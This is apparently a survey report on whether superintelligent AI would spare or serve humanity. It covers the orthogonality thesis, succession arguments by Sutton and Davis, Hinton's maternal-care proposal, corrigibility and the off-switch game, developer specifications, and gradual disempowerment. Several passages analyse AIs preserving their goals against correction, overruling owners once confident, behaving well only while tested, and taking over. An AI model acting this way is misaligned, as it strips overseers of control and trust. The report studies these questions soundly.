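Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in the same 2012 paper as instrumental convergence, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

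Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a philosophy blog, observes that intelligence in this narrower sense guarantees neither wisdom nor benevolence, although people like to think that intelligence brings both. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

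The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could believe that killing humans is wrong and still have no desire to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An AI's existing desires might be strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

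Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still be an excellent planner, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, full rationality might require grasping moral truths and being moved by them, but an AI could lack that part of rationality and still be better than any human at getting what it wanted. This reply challenges both the second and third premises.

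In *General purpose intelligence*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis and argues that its opponents must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue, however hard anyone tried to build one. A reader of his essay proposes a narrower claim, that if an agent with a certain goal can exist, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal can exist too. The narrower claim would be enough for the pessimists, because some people have been untroubled by the suffering of others, and it is hard to see why being better at planning would have made them care.

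The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses. The pessimists assume a general intelligence that can think about anything when they predict that an AI would outwit humanity, but one that chooses means and never questions ends when they predict that it would keep a monstrous goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence could also ask whether its goals are worth pursuing.

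An AI can ask whether its goals are good, but it needs some standard by which to answer. An AI that wanted only paperclips would judge the goal of making paperclips by how many paperclips it led to, and would approve of it. Reflection could make more difference to an AI with mixed or vague goals, as humans have, because it might side with its kinder motives against the others, though it would need to have those kinder motives already.

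The thesis is also weaker than some of its supporters suggest. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. He also suggests that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit that person's motives. So the thesis shows that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but leaves open whether AIs trained on human writing would be kind. That depends on how people make them, which is why the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build in something like a mother's care for her child.

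### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

An AI that moral truths could not motivate might still have a selfish reason to be kind. In his letter *On Master and Slave*, the Roman philosopher Seneca advises people to treat their inferiors as they would want their betters to treat them. He points out that men of distinguished birth, already on their way to the Senate, had ended up as a shepherd and the caretaker of a cottage through misfortune. He then imagines his reader objecting, "But I have no master!" and answers that the reader is still young and may have one yet.

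The mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, proposed much the same rule and called it the "meta-golden rule". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge found it hard to say, in terms of game theory, what anyone would gain by following the rule. But he suggested that if humans could follow it, that might be evidence about how plausible such kindness is in the universe.

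A selfish AI would gain by following the rule if

q × L > c

where c is the cost of treating humans well, L is what the AI would lose if a stronger being treated it badly, and q is the chance that treating humans well would prevent that loss. Suppose c is a billionth of the AI's resources, about the most that Greenblatt thinks a habitable Earth would take, and L is everything it has. Then q has to be only a little more than one in a billion.

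This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because q is the chance that the AI meets a stronger being that also finds out how the AI treated humans and cares about it. A being that wanted only paperclips would take apart a kind AI as readily as a cruel one. Another might prefer AIs that had left it more resources, in which case sparing humans would count against the AI.

An AI that was certain it would never meet anything stronger would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. Such certainty could also weaken the rule for everyone else. The next strongest being could not earn the strongest one's kindness by setting a good example, so it would have no selfish reason to set one. The same reasoning applies to each weaker being in turn, down to the AI deciding what to do with humans. The rule therefore depends on uncertainty about which being is strongest. An AI might be unsure whether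 it would meet aliens, or whether it was in a simulation of the kind Matolcsi describes. It would have less to fear from later generations of AI if it could build them to share its goals.

Seneca asked masters to be kinder to their slaves but did not call for an end to slavery. An AI could likewise follow his rule by giving people good food and excellent doctors while still making every important decision for them. But if the AI most wanted a superior to let it run its own affairs, following the rule would mean letting humans run theirs.

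The rule is prominent in Jean-Paul Van Belle's July 2026 paper, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. Van Belle, of the University of Cape Town, asks how a sentient superintelligence, meaning one that has experiences, might judge humanity. He proposes eight principles it might hold and states his confidence in each, but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports them.

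| Principle | What it would mean | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | An AI treats humans as it hopes its own successors will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | More conscious AIs are more compassionate and just | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | AIs judge individuals separately from humanity as a whole | High |
| Increasing variety | AIs differ morally more than humans do, for better and worse | High |
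| Insurance | AIs preserve humans in case they have qualities that AIs cannot reproduce | High |
| Precaution | AIs protect beings that might be able to suffer | High |
| Bloodline | AIs favour humans as their parents | Low |
| Gradualism | AIs give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species | High |

The principle of increasing morality comes closest to the hope that intelligence brings moral concern, but it is one of only two principles in which Van Belle has low confidence. He notes that power corrupts, and that AIs might become very powerful without becoming more conscious. He is more confident in the principles of increasing variety and gradualism, which could both be bad for humans. Increasing variety allows for AIs more malicious than people can imagine, and under gradualism AIs would put their own needs first.

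The paper also assumes that a sentient superintelligence would have moral beliefs and act on them, which Bostrom disputes. It therefore lists what a moral AI might think without showing that an AI would be moral. Van Belle also imagines a scorecard on which AIs rate humanity's part in creating them, with high marks for investment and low marks for reflection on how humans and AIs might coexist. Yet he doubts that AIs would feel they owed their makers anything, so it is unclear how much a good score would help.

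### Keeping humans because they are interesting

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has suggested a motive for sparing humans that does not depend on moral truths. In a television interview in April 2023, he said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared such an AI to humans, who could hunt down all the chimpanzees but are glad they exist.

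The usual reply is that an AI could satisfy its curiosity with a few specimens or good records. It could scan several thousand brains, store every book and film, and preserve one or two villages. This would probably take far fewer resources than leaving the Earth habitable.

Some subjects do need a large living population to study. An AI that wanted to see how languages change, or how a financial panic spreads, might need millions of people who did not know what would happen next. But it would also have to find studying them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same resources, including inventing new kinds of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parable about an AI that fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in their book's online supplement under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. The shows are very complex because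 no two puppets say the same things, but everyone who could have watched them is dead.

Even an AI that wanted to keep humans alive might not treat them well. Van Belle notes that some people value rhinoceroses for their horns and sharks for their fins. He hopes that AIs would value human capacities they might be unable to reproduce, such as the capacity to love, enjoy a meal or have one's heart broken. But an AI could value these capacities and still harm people, for example by causing heartbreak because it found it interesting.

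Curiosity could give an AI a reason to leave people alone, since interfering might spoil what it wanted to observe. Biologists who study wild chimpanzees don't usually break up their fights. Under such an observer, humans might keep their governments, but also their wars and diseases. They would make more of their own decisions than under a benevolent ruler but have worse lives, and the AI could end the arrangement whenever it lost interest.

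### A moral AI with better uses for the Earth

Finally, the argument for moral concern assumes that an AI following moral truths would protect humans. But humans have a poor claim to special treatment if morality is impartial, giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them.

Suppose an AI could create digital minds with lives as good as human ones, each running on 100 watts. A human body uses about the same, but the average American uses nearly 100 times as much once heating, transport and industry are included. The AI could therefore support nearly 100 of these minds for every American it replaced. If it cared only about total well-being, it would make the exchange, because it would count people's fear and grief as a loss much smaller than the gain.

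The same problem arises if developers choose a moral theory themselves and build it in. Santa Clara University's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* cites a warning by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that a powerful machine following a familiar moral theory might mistreat or even kill people. For example, a machine whose only aim was to end suffering could achieve it by painlessly killing everyone capable of suffering. In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, Cox (2015) criticises mainstream ethics for seeking universal and absolute judgements through procedures that one reasoner can carry out alone. An AI that reasoned this way would not have to consult the people affected.

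But not all moral theories add up well-being in this way. If Gewirth was right, people have rights to freedom and well-being that an AI could not justifiably set aside merely because 100 other minds would benefit. An AI that respected these rights would also leave people more authority over their own lives than one that cared only about their happiness.

An AI might also be unsure which moral theory was true. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in their 2021 chapter *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them far more than humans could, and the rest to humans. Someone who cared only about total well-being would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be extremely rich. The human share would be 100,000 times the billionth of resources that Greenblatt allows for a habitable Earth. An AI certain that it should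 maximise well-being would still want the last 0.01 per cent, so on this question humans would be safer with an AI that had some moral doubts.

### The case for succession

Some people would not regard the replacement of humanity by AIs as a failure. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to create reinforcement learning, thinks that succession is inevitable and encourages people to feel positive about it. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives the argument in four steps:

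1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton includes technologically enhanced humans among the possible successors. He describes the change as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people design AIs, which will be able to design others. He says humans can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He warns humans against feeling entitled to always get their way because they were here first.

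Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton said that some AIs, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools, and could live peacefully with people who had different goals. He thought it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves. In his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he again preferred decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. But Yudkowsky and Soares also quote him asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans had themselves succeeded many predecessors.

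Patel accepts all four steps but replies that kinship does not make a successor good. The Nazis were human, he says, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He compares AIs to children, whose parents try to give them decent values without planning every detail of their lives. Sutton asks whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He agrees that change should be voluntary, and by that standard a takeover that killed everyone would be a bad succession.

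Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it desirable. Hinton also thinks AIs will probably take over and that humanity is likely a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, but he told an audience at the University of Toronto that he hoped he was wrong.

Ginevra Davis makes a more ambitious case in *The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena magazine. She starts from Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then is no longer needed. Davis suggests that playing this role could be the meaning of human life, writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Evolution could never have assembled a computer chip directly, but it could produce carbon-based creatures clever enough to make one.

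Davis knows that having a purpose is not enough to give life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined humans learning that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why they existed but would hardly make their lives meaningful. Davis thinks people want a purpose that matters on a cosmic scale, has a personal connection to them and is good. Creating superintelligence would certainly matter on a cosmic scale. It would also be personal, because developers train AIs on human writing, from great novels to idle posts, so a superintelligence would carry traces of nearly everyone who had written online.

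Davis calls the claim that it would be good the most tenuous of the three. She accepts that digital minds might lack some essential moral sense, and that an indifferent AI might destroy humanity without meaning to. But she sees no reason to assume that silicon minds would be worse judges of goodness than carbon ones, and she hopes that a far more intelligent mind might discover what goodness is. This is the second premise of the argument for moral concern. Her case also needs the third, because an AI that discovered what was good might not care to bring it about. If the orthogonality thesis is true, replacing humans with something more intelligent would not by itself make the future better.

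### Doubts about the successors

In reply to the advocates of succession, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on chips and have strange values, but they doubt that AIs would have lives of value. They even think humanity should build superintelligence one day, once people understand far better how to do it. But they fear that one built soon might not be conscious. Even a conscious one might not want to create other conscious beings, so it could use up whole galaxies without anyone in them enjoying anything.

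They also argue that respect for alien ways of life is a reason not to give an AI total power. An AI that did not share this respect might prevent any other civilisation from arising within its reach, so tolerating it could end all variety among civilisations.

This reply would be much weaker if AIs had rich and happy lives and welcomed other minds. Some people would still object to succession out of loyalty to their own kind. Musk took roughly this position in an argument with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who accused him of favouring humans over digital life. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans, and thought the right question for anyone who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says she has little to say to people who welcome human extinction.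 She writes for those who want humanity to survive, perhaps because they are parents, or because of an "atavistic attachment to our own kind". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, also defends human primacy in the 2026 debate over handover.

People can be loyal to humanity without proving that humans are better than AIs, just as a mother can save her own child from a fire without showing that the child next door deserved it less. But others can appeal to their own attachments too. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* points out that if everyone is free to pursue what they happen to want, AI researchers are free to build powerful AIs, and those AIs are then free to pursue their own aims. Succession could then happen without anyone believing that it was for the best. Loyalty to humanity can still give people a reason to stop those researchers while they still can, but it gives an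 AI that has already taken over no reason to spare them.

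## The case for building in care or obedience

If intelligence does not make AIs kind, developers could try, before AIs become powerful, to give them a reason to treat people well. Some researchers want developers to build in care, so that AIs want people to flourish. If this worked, it would protect people. Others want obedience, which would keep people in charge because AIs would do what people tell them and let people correct them. If a diabetic ordered a third slice of cake, a caring robot might hide the cake, while an obedient one would serve it.

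### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton thinks attempts to keep AIs obedient will fail. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that technology companies wanted to keep AIs submissive, and that machines much smarter than people would find ways around this. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his warning that AIs might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Hinton expects any clever AI that can act for itself to try to stay alive and gain more control, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

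He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. The baby can't outwit or overpower her, but she gets up when it cries because her instinct pushes her to look after it, he said in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, quotes his advice to think of AIs as our mothers and not as our "ridiculous assistants".

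Hinton told a Toronto audience that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. Not every AI in a population would then have to care about people, as long as those that did were strong enough to restrain the others. BetaKit reports that Hinton called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

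But most mothers would save their own child before a stranger's. An AI that favored its users this way might help them cheat everyone else, and AIs devoted to rival countries could fight a war for them. Hinton hopes that countries will cooperate on the research because they all want AI to support people rather than replace them, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Even if they share a method for making AIs care, they might still disagree about whom the AIs should care for most.

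### Why an AI might keep the instinct

An AI that could rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people, but Hinton expects that most caring AIs would not want to. A mother whose baby cries at night may want to sleep, but she would not give up the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Zhao (2025) reports Hinton making the same point about mothers whose lives would be easier without that instinct.

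The reasoning is that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose an AI could score human welfare and its own ease on the same scale, and expected these results:

| | Human welfare | AI's own ease |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the instinct** | 100 | 20 |
| **Delete it** | 30 | 90 |

If it gives human welfare *w* times as much weight as its own ease, it will keep the instinct when

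100w + 20 > 30w + 90

which is true when *w* is greater than 1. With these numbers, the AI keeps its care exactly when it cares more about people than about itself, as Hinton requires. After deleting the instinct it would look only at its own ease and be pleased with the result, but that later AI does not get to make the decision.

Goal preservation would protect bad goals as well as good ones. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, perhaps because it measured welfare by counting smiles, would have the same reason to keep that idea and to stop its developers from fixing it. The developers might have to get the AI's care for people right before it was strong enough to resist them. Goal preservation also covers only changes that the AI makes knowingly. Further training could gradually remove its care, or it could make a mistake when designing its successor.

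### Whether anyone can build a mother

Hinton said at Ai4 that he didn't know exactly how to build such an AI. When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether anyone had started work on the idea, he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is a small attempt. It starts from the idea that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In a tiny simulated world, a "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. When a person in this world gets thirsty, the child has two steps to bring them water, but it also earns reward from a task of its own.

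The child learns to score every possible action from 0 to 1 by the harm it would lead to, with higher scores for less harm. If any action scores at least 0.5, a veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5. Suppose someone asks for water, two steps remain, and the only water is poisoned. Serving it scores 0. Carrying on with its own task scores 0.2, because the child would then have too little time to help safely. Swapping the water scores 1, so the child has to do that.

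Balogh shows why vetoing harmful actions is safer than discounting their value. If the child only cut the value of harmful actions to a tenth, one worth 1,000 to it would still beat a harmless action worth 50. With the veto and some protections during further learning, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the programmer had defined harm in advance, the main water world had only 27 kinds of situation, and the child could not alter the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its care if it could, so the experiment does not test Hinton's boldest claim.

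Checking a real system would be harder. Hinton describes a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI notices people are testing it and behaves well until they stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out more generally that researchers have no established way to ensure that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first.

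Other critics doubt that there is any maternal instinct to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, notes that many mothers feel no immediate bond with their babies and that attachment often develops over time. She cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men built up the idea of an automatic instinct over decades and called it science. This objection applies more to Hinton's wording than to his plan. If mothers learn to care, that is mildly encouraging, since AIs also learn, but learned care sometimes fails. Hinton has said that mothers also feel social pressure to look after their babies, but a superintelligence might face such pressure only from other AIs.

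The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie concludes that machines could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee their behaviour once their incentives changed. A simulation that never failed would keep people just as safe, so the worry about incentives matters more than whether the care is real. That worry also applies to real care, since people have abandoned those they loved when staying required a great enough sacrifice.

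Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants to hard-wire AIs so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, and only within guardrails. Some guardrails are as simple as not running people over, but they also include empathy and subservience to humans. Hinton also recommends building in care, but he thinks AIs' submission cannot last. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, rejects Hinton's comparison of people to babies because she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency.

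Li's complaint points to the model's main limit, which is that a baby can make its mother come but can't decide what she does when she arrives. She vaccinates it while it screams and takes scissors away from it even when it wants them. Parents usually overrule their children less as the children grow up, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, AI mothers would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Hinton describes the baby as controlling its mother, but in this report's terms the baby is protected and not in charge.

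### Obedience and the off switch

*Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to let humans correct it, retrain it or shut it down. A 2015 paper of that name by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong sets out what this would require. A corrigible AI would not deceive its programmers or tamper with its shutdown button. If the button broke, the AI would repair it or report the fault. It would also make sure that any AIs it built were corrigible.

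Rewarding an AI for being shut down is not enough to keep humans in charge. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the AI. It then has a reason to disable its shutdown button if shutdown is worth 0, and a reason to frighten people into pressing the button if shutdown is worth 12. If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the AI is indifferent between the two outcomes, but it has no reason to repair a broken button.

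In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want. Imagine an AI that runs a farm and is thinking of draining a pond to water a field. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner would welcome this, which makes it worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she loves the pond, which makes it worth −20. The AI wants whatever is best for her, and it has three options:

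- **Drain the pond without asking:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Propose the plan and let her switch it off:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The last option is best because the owner knows what she wants, so she lets the AI continue if the plan is good and stops it if the plan is bad. The AI therefore has its own reason to keep the off switch working, since she can use the switch to prevent a mistake.

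Letting the owner decide can help even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, letting her decide is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than doing nothing as long as she is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

### When the AI knows better

The reason to defer weakens as the AI learns. Let *p* be its probability that the plan is good. It does better by overruling the owner when

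10pe > 20(1 − p)(1 − e)

The left side is the expected loss from her stopping good plans, and the right side is the expected loss from carrying out bad plans that she would have stopped. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the AI will overrule her once it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the plan is good. If it is 99 per cent sure, draining the pond at once is worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth about 8.9.

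Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to watch and listen to them. Once it has learned everything they can teach it, their orders give it no more information, and it will do whatever it estimates is best. It may still be uncertain, but letting people switch it off would no longer reduce that uncertainty. A million AIs that shared what they learned about people might reach that point quickly.

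An AI that understood the owner's wishes better than she did would protect her by overruling her, so she would no longer be in charge. The outcome is worse if the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose its programmers forgot that people might love a pond, and it is 99 per cent sure of a plan that is actually worth −20. The owner would stop the plan nine times out of ten, but the AI would treat her objection as one of her mistakes. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming errors like this can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The off-switch game therefore gives humans authority only while the AI treats them as a useful source of information, and an off switch matters most when the AI is wrong about whether they are one.

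### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave and which it uses to train them. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. This priority generally comes before Claude's broader ethical views when they conflict. Anthropic does not want the priority to depend on Claude's other values or on doubts about its own judgement, so Claude should not resist correction even if it is sure it knows better and is right.

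Anthropic does not ask Claude for complete obedience. Claude may argue, or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their control, or resist shutdown and retraining. If someone stole the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist being switched off. Anthropic accepts that this could have bad results when disobedience would be right. It argues that people cannot yet verify an AI's motives, so they need an AI they can trust on the evidence they have.

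Anthropic also tries to give Claude good values, partly as insurance. If training fails to make the model corrigible, its care for people might still protect them, and if its values turn out badly, humans can correct them. This insurance protects less if one flaw in training spoils both corrigibility and values. Who does the correcting also matters. Anthropic's official processes have the final say over Claude by default, though Anthropic tells Claude never to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

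OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in December 2025, relies more on instructions. OpenAI's most basic rules take priority, followed by the rules of businesses that build on its models, and then the requests of individual users. A model may pursue only the goals that follow from these instructions and from the Spec. It must not adopt the additional goals of preserving itself, avoiding shutdown, or gathering computing power and other resources. OpenAI also states as a principle that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour.

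Such a ban does not by itself deal with instrumental convergence, but OpenAI has another rule for that. A model working by itself on a long task should have a scope, agreed in advance, that limits the subgoals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause, and it should stop after a set time unless someone renews its permission. Experiments can test whether models follow such rules under pressure.

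### What ants would ask for

Care and obedience both require humans to convey what matters to them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that humans can do this and asks whether they would like the result. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs in the voices of seven of these humans. The humans do what the ants want as the ants themselves would understand it, which is how people usually think of aligning AI.

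| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges for ants and spear anteaters, but study nothing | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans are not especially troubled |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges |
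| Study the world, but only give the ants information | They can point to food and predators but cannot explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but an antifungal is forbidden |
| Anything that leaves the sacred Ant Hill unchanged | They guard the ants from laboratories on many planets, and the ants never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood as much as humans | A council guesses, and engineers prepare to send some ants out at close to the speed of light |

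If the humans do only what ants can understand, the fungus kills the colonies. Humans who go further do things no ant could have asked for or forbidden, such as building anteater farms, which ants cannot conceive of. The council at least tries to find out what ants would want, but an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant any more. Conitzer argues that if the council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

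Unlike the ants, people know that they may be missing something. A patient who has never heard of fungal cell walls can still understand "this medicine will stop the deaths" and agree to take it. Humans could likewise tell an AI to warn them of dangers they had not imagined, describe the likely results in ordinary words and wait for an answer. This would have saved Conitzer's ants from the fungus. It would help less when people could not understand even the results of a choice, such as whether to accept a form of existence with no human equivalent.

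Conitzer suggests that if a superintelligence is not too far beyond people, they could still take a useful part in decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that anyone can be confident the gap will be that small, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He thinks many alignment methods may work for AIs that are dangerous because of their speed, numbers or special skills, but not for an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. For that case, he thinks researchers may have to settle old philosophical questions, including whether there are moral truths that an AI could discover without being told.

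Hinton's model is more exposed to this problem than the off-switch game is, because a cry contains even less information than an order. Babies can't ask for things like vaccinations, and they do well because their mothers were once babies and know roughly what babies need. An AI mother would have to learn what humans need without ever having been one.

### Whether a kind master is good enough

Sparrow would object even if developers solved all these problems and built a superintelligence that understood people and would always care about them. He thinks people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will. He uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Humans could not pass it with a superintelligence. They would have reason to flatter it and avoid annoying it, and would find it hard to plan while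 wondering how it might react. He compares this to the position of many women and employees whom someone else can harm on a whim.

Sparrow thinks humans could be free alongside a superintelligence only if it were impossible for it to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed never to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a machine with one would be a genuine agent. The limit also carries the same danger as goal preservation, because even a perfectly friendly AI's fixed idea of human interests might no longer match what people thought their interests were.

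The philosopher Morgan Luck replied in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. He compares such a superintelligence to God, who, as many believers describe him, could interfere in any human choice and answers to nobody. On Pettit's definition, God dominates everyone, and nobody could overthrow him. Yet many believers find his power comforting because they are certain that he is good. If they are right about their own interests, domination by a perfectly good being may be a small loss or none.

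Believers usually hold that God cannot be other than good, but an AI would be built by developers working to deadlines, and it would have bugs. Luck's case is therefore strongest for an AI that is certain to be kind, and nobody knows how to get that certainty. Sparrow's objection applies even to an AI that is certain to be kind, but it then rests only on the value of freedom. Some people would give up a good deal of that freedom to end cancer and war. Others already live under dictators and might see a kind AI as an improvement. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards the prospect as a threat.

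The choice would also be unusually hard to reverse. A country that welcomes a benevolent dictator can hope to depose his cruel son, but people who accepted a superintelligence as their master and later came to agree with Sparrow could regain their freedom only if it let them go.

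## The case that competition would sideline humans whatever AIs want

Humans could lose their authority without anyone choosing it and without any AI wanting it, if organisations that leave people out of decisions keep outcompeting those that consult them. This could happen even if the AIs were perfectly obedient, because pressure from rivals could lead their owners to tell them to do more and more without waiting for human approval.

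### The price of waiting for a person

Suppose two firms make batteries, and each has an AI that can design an improvement in one day. The first firm puts every design straight into production. The second waits four days while a manager checks each design, so it makes 73 improvements a year while its rival makes 365. If both AIs become ten times as fast, the first firm makes 3,650 improvements a year, but the second still waits four days for each check and makes only 89. The manager works as quickly as before, but her checks now slow the firm down by a factor of 41 instead of 5.

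Her checks would be worth the delay if she caught enough expensive mistakes, but she would catch fewer as the AI improved. She could also approve designs in batches, but to keep up with the rival she would have to approve about 300 a month. That is too many to examine properly, so the AI would be making the decisions even though she signed every design.

An army has even less time to wait. If a missile will arrive in 90 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to approve the interception, her approval comes too late. A ministry has no direct competitor, but a country whose officials take a year to approve a factory may lose it to one where AIs approve it in an hour.

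Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes where this could lead in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on his blog Hyperdimensional that gives his own views, not his employer's. He imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than people can, even people who use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to withdraw. If this happens across the economy, the market may serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball stresses that no AI has to rebel and no owner has to want people to lose power, since each act of delegation can make sense by itself.

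An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon thinks this pull is already visible. In a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he says that organisations end up trying to bring about the machine future faster and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever they first set out to do. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but he works at one of the companies in question.

Competition pushes people out of jobs only where rivals are free to do without them. Autopilots do most of the flying on large airliners, but regulators still require two pilots in the cockpit. No airline loses business by employing them, because its competitors have to employ them too. A law could protect the battery manager in the same way, as long as no other country gained by doing without one. Human roles in armies are harder to protect this way because no regulator has authority over rival armies.

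### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot do well for long if people do very badly. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AIs did the work, it would no longer hold, and people would also find it harder to steer, since voters and customers have more influence when they can also go on strike.

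Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people get most of their money from work. If AIs take over the work, firms will sell to whoever can still pay, such as shareholders, governments and other firms that need chips and electricity. A town's bakery might close while a plant that makes transformers for data centres opens. People who own shares would still have an income, but they would find it harder to direct firms whose business they no longer understood.

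Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who taxes wages loses money when workers fall ill or strike, and conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A ruler who taxes automated factories and commands automated police has neither problem, and so could ignore the people without being any more wicked than rulers are now.

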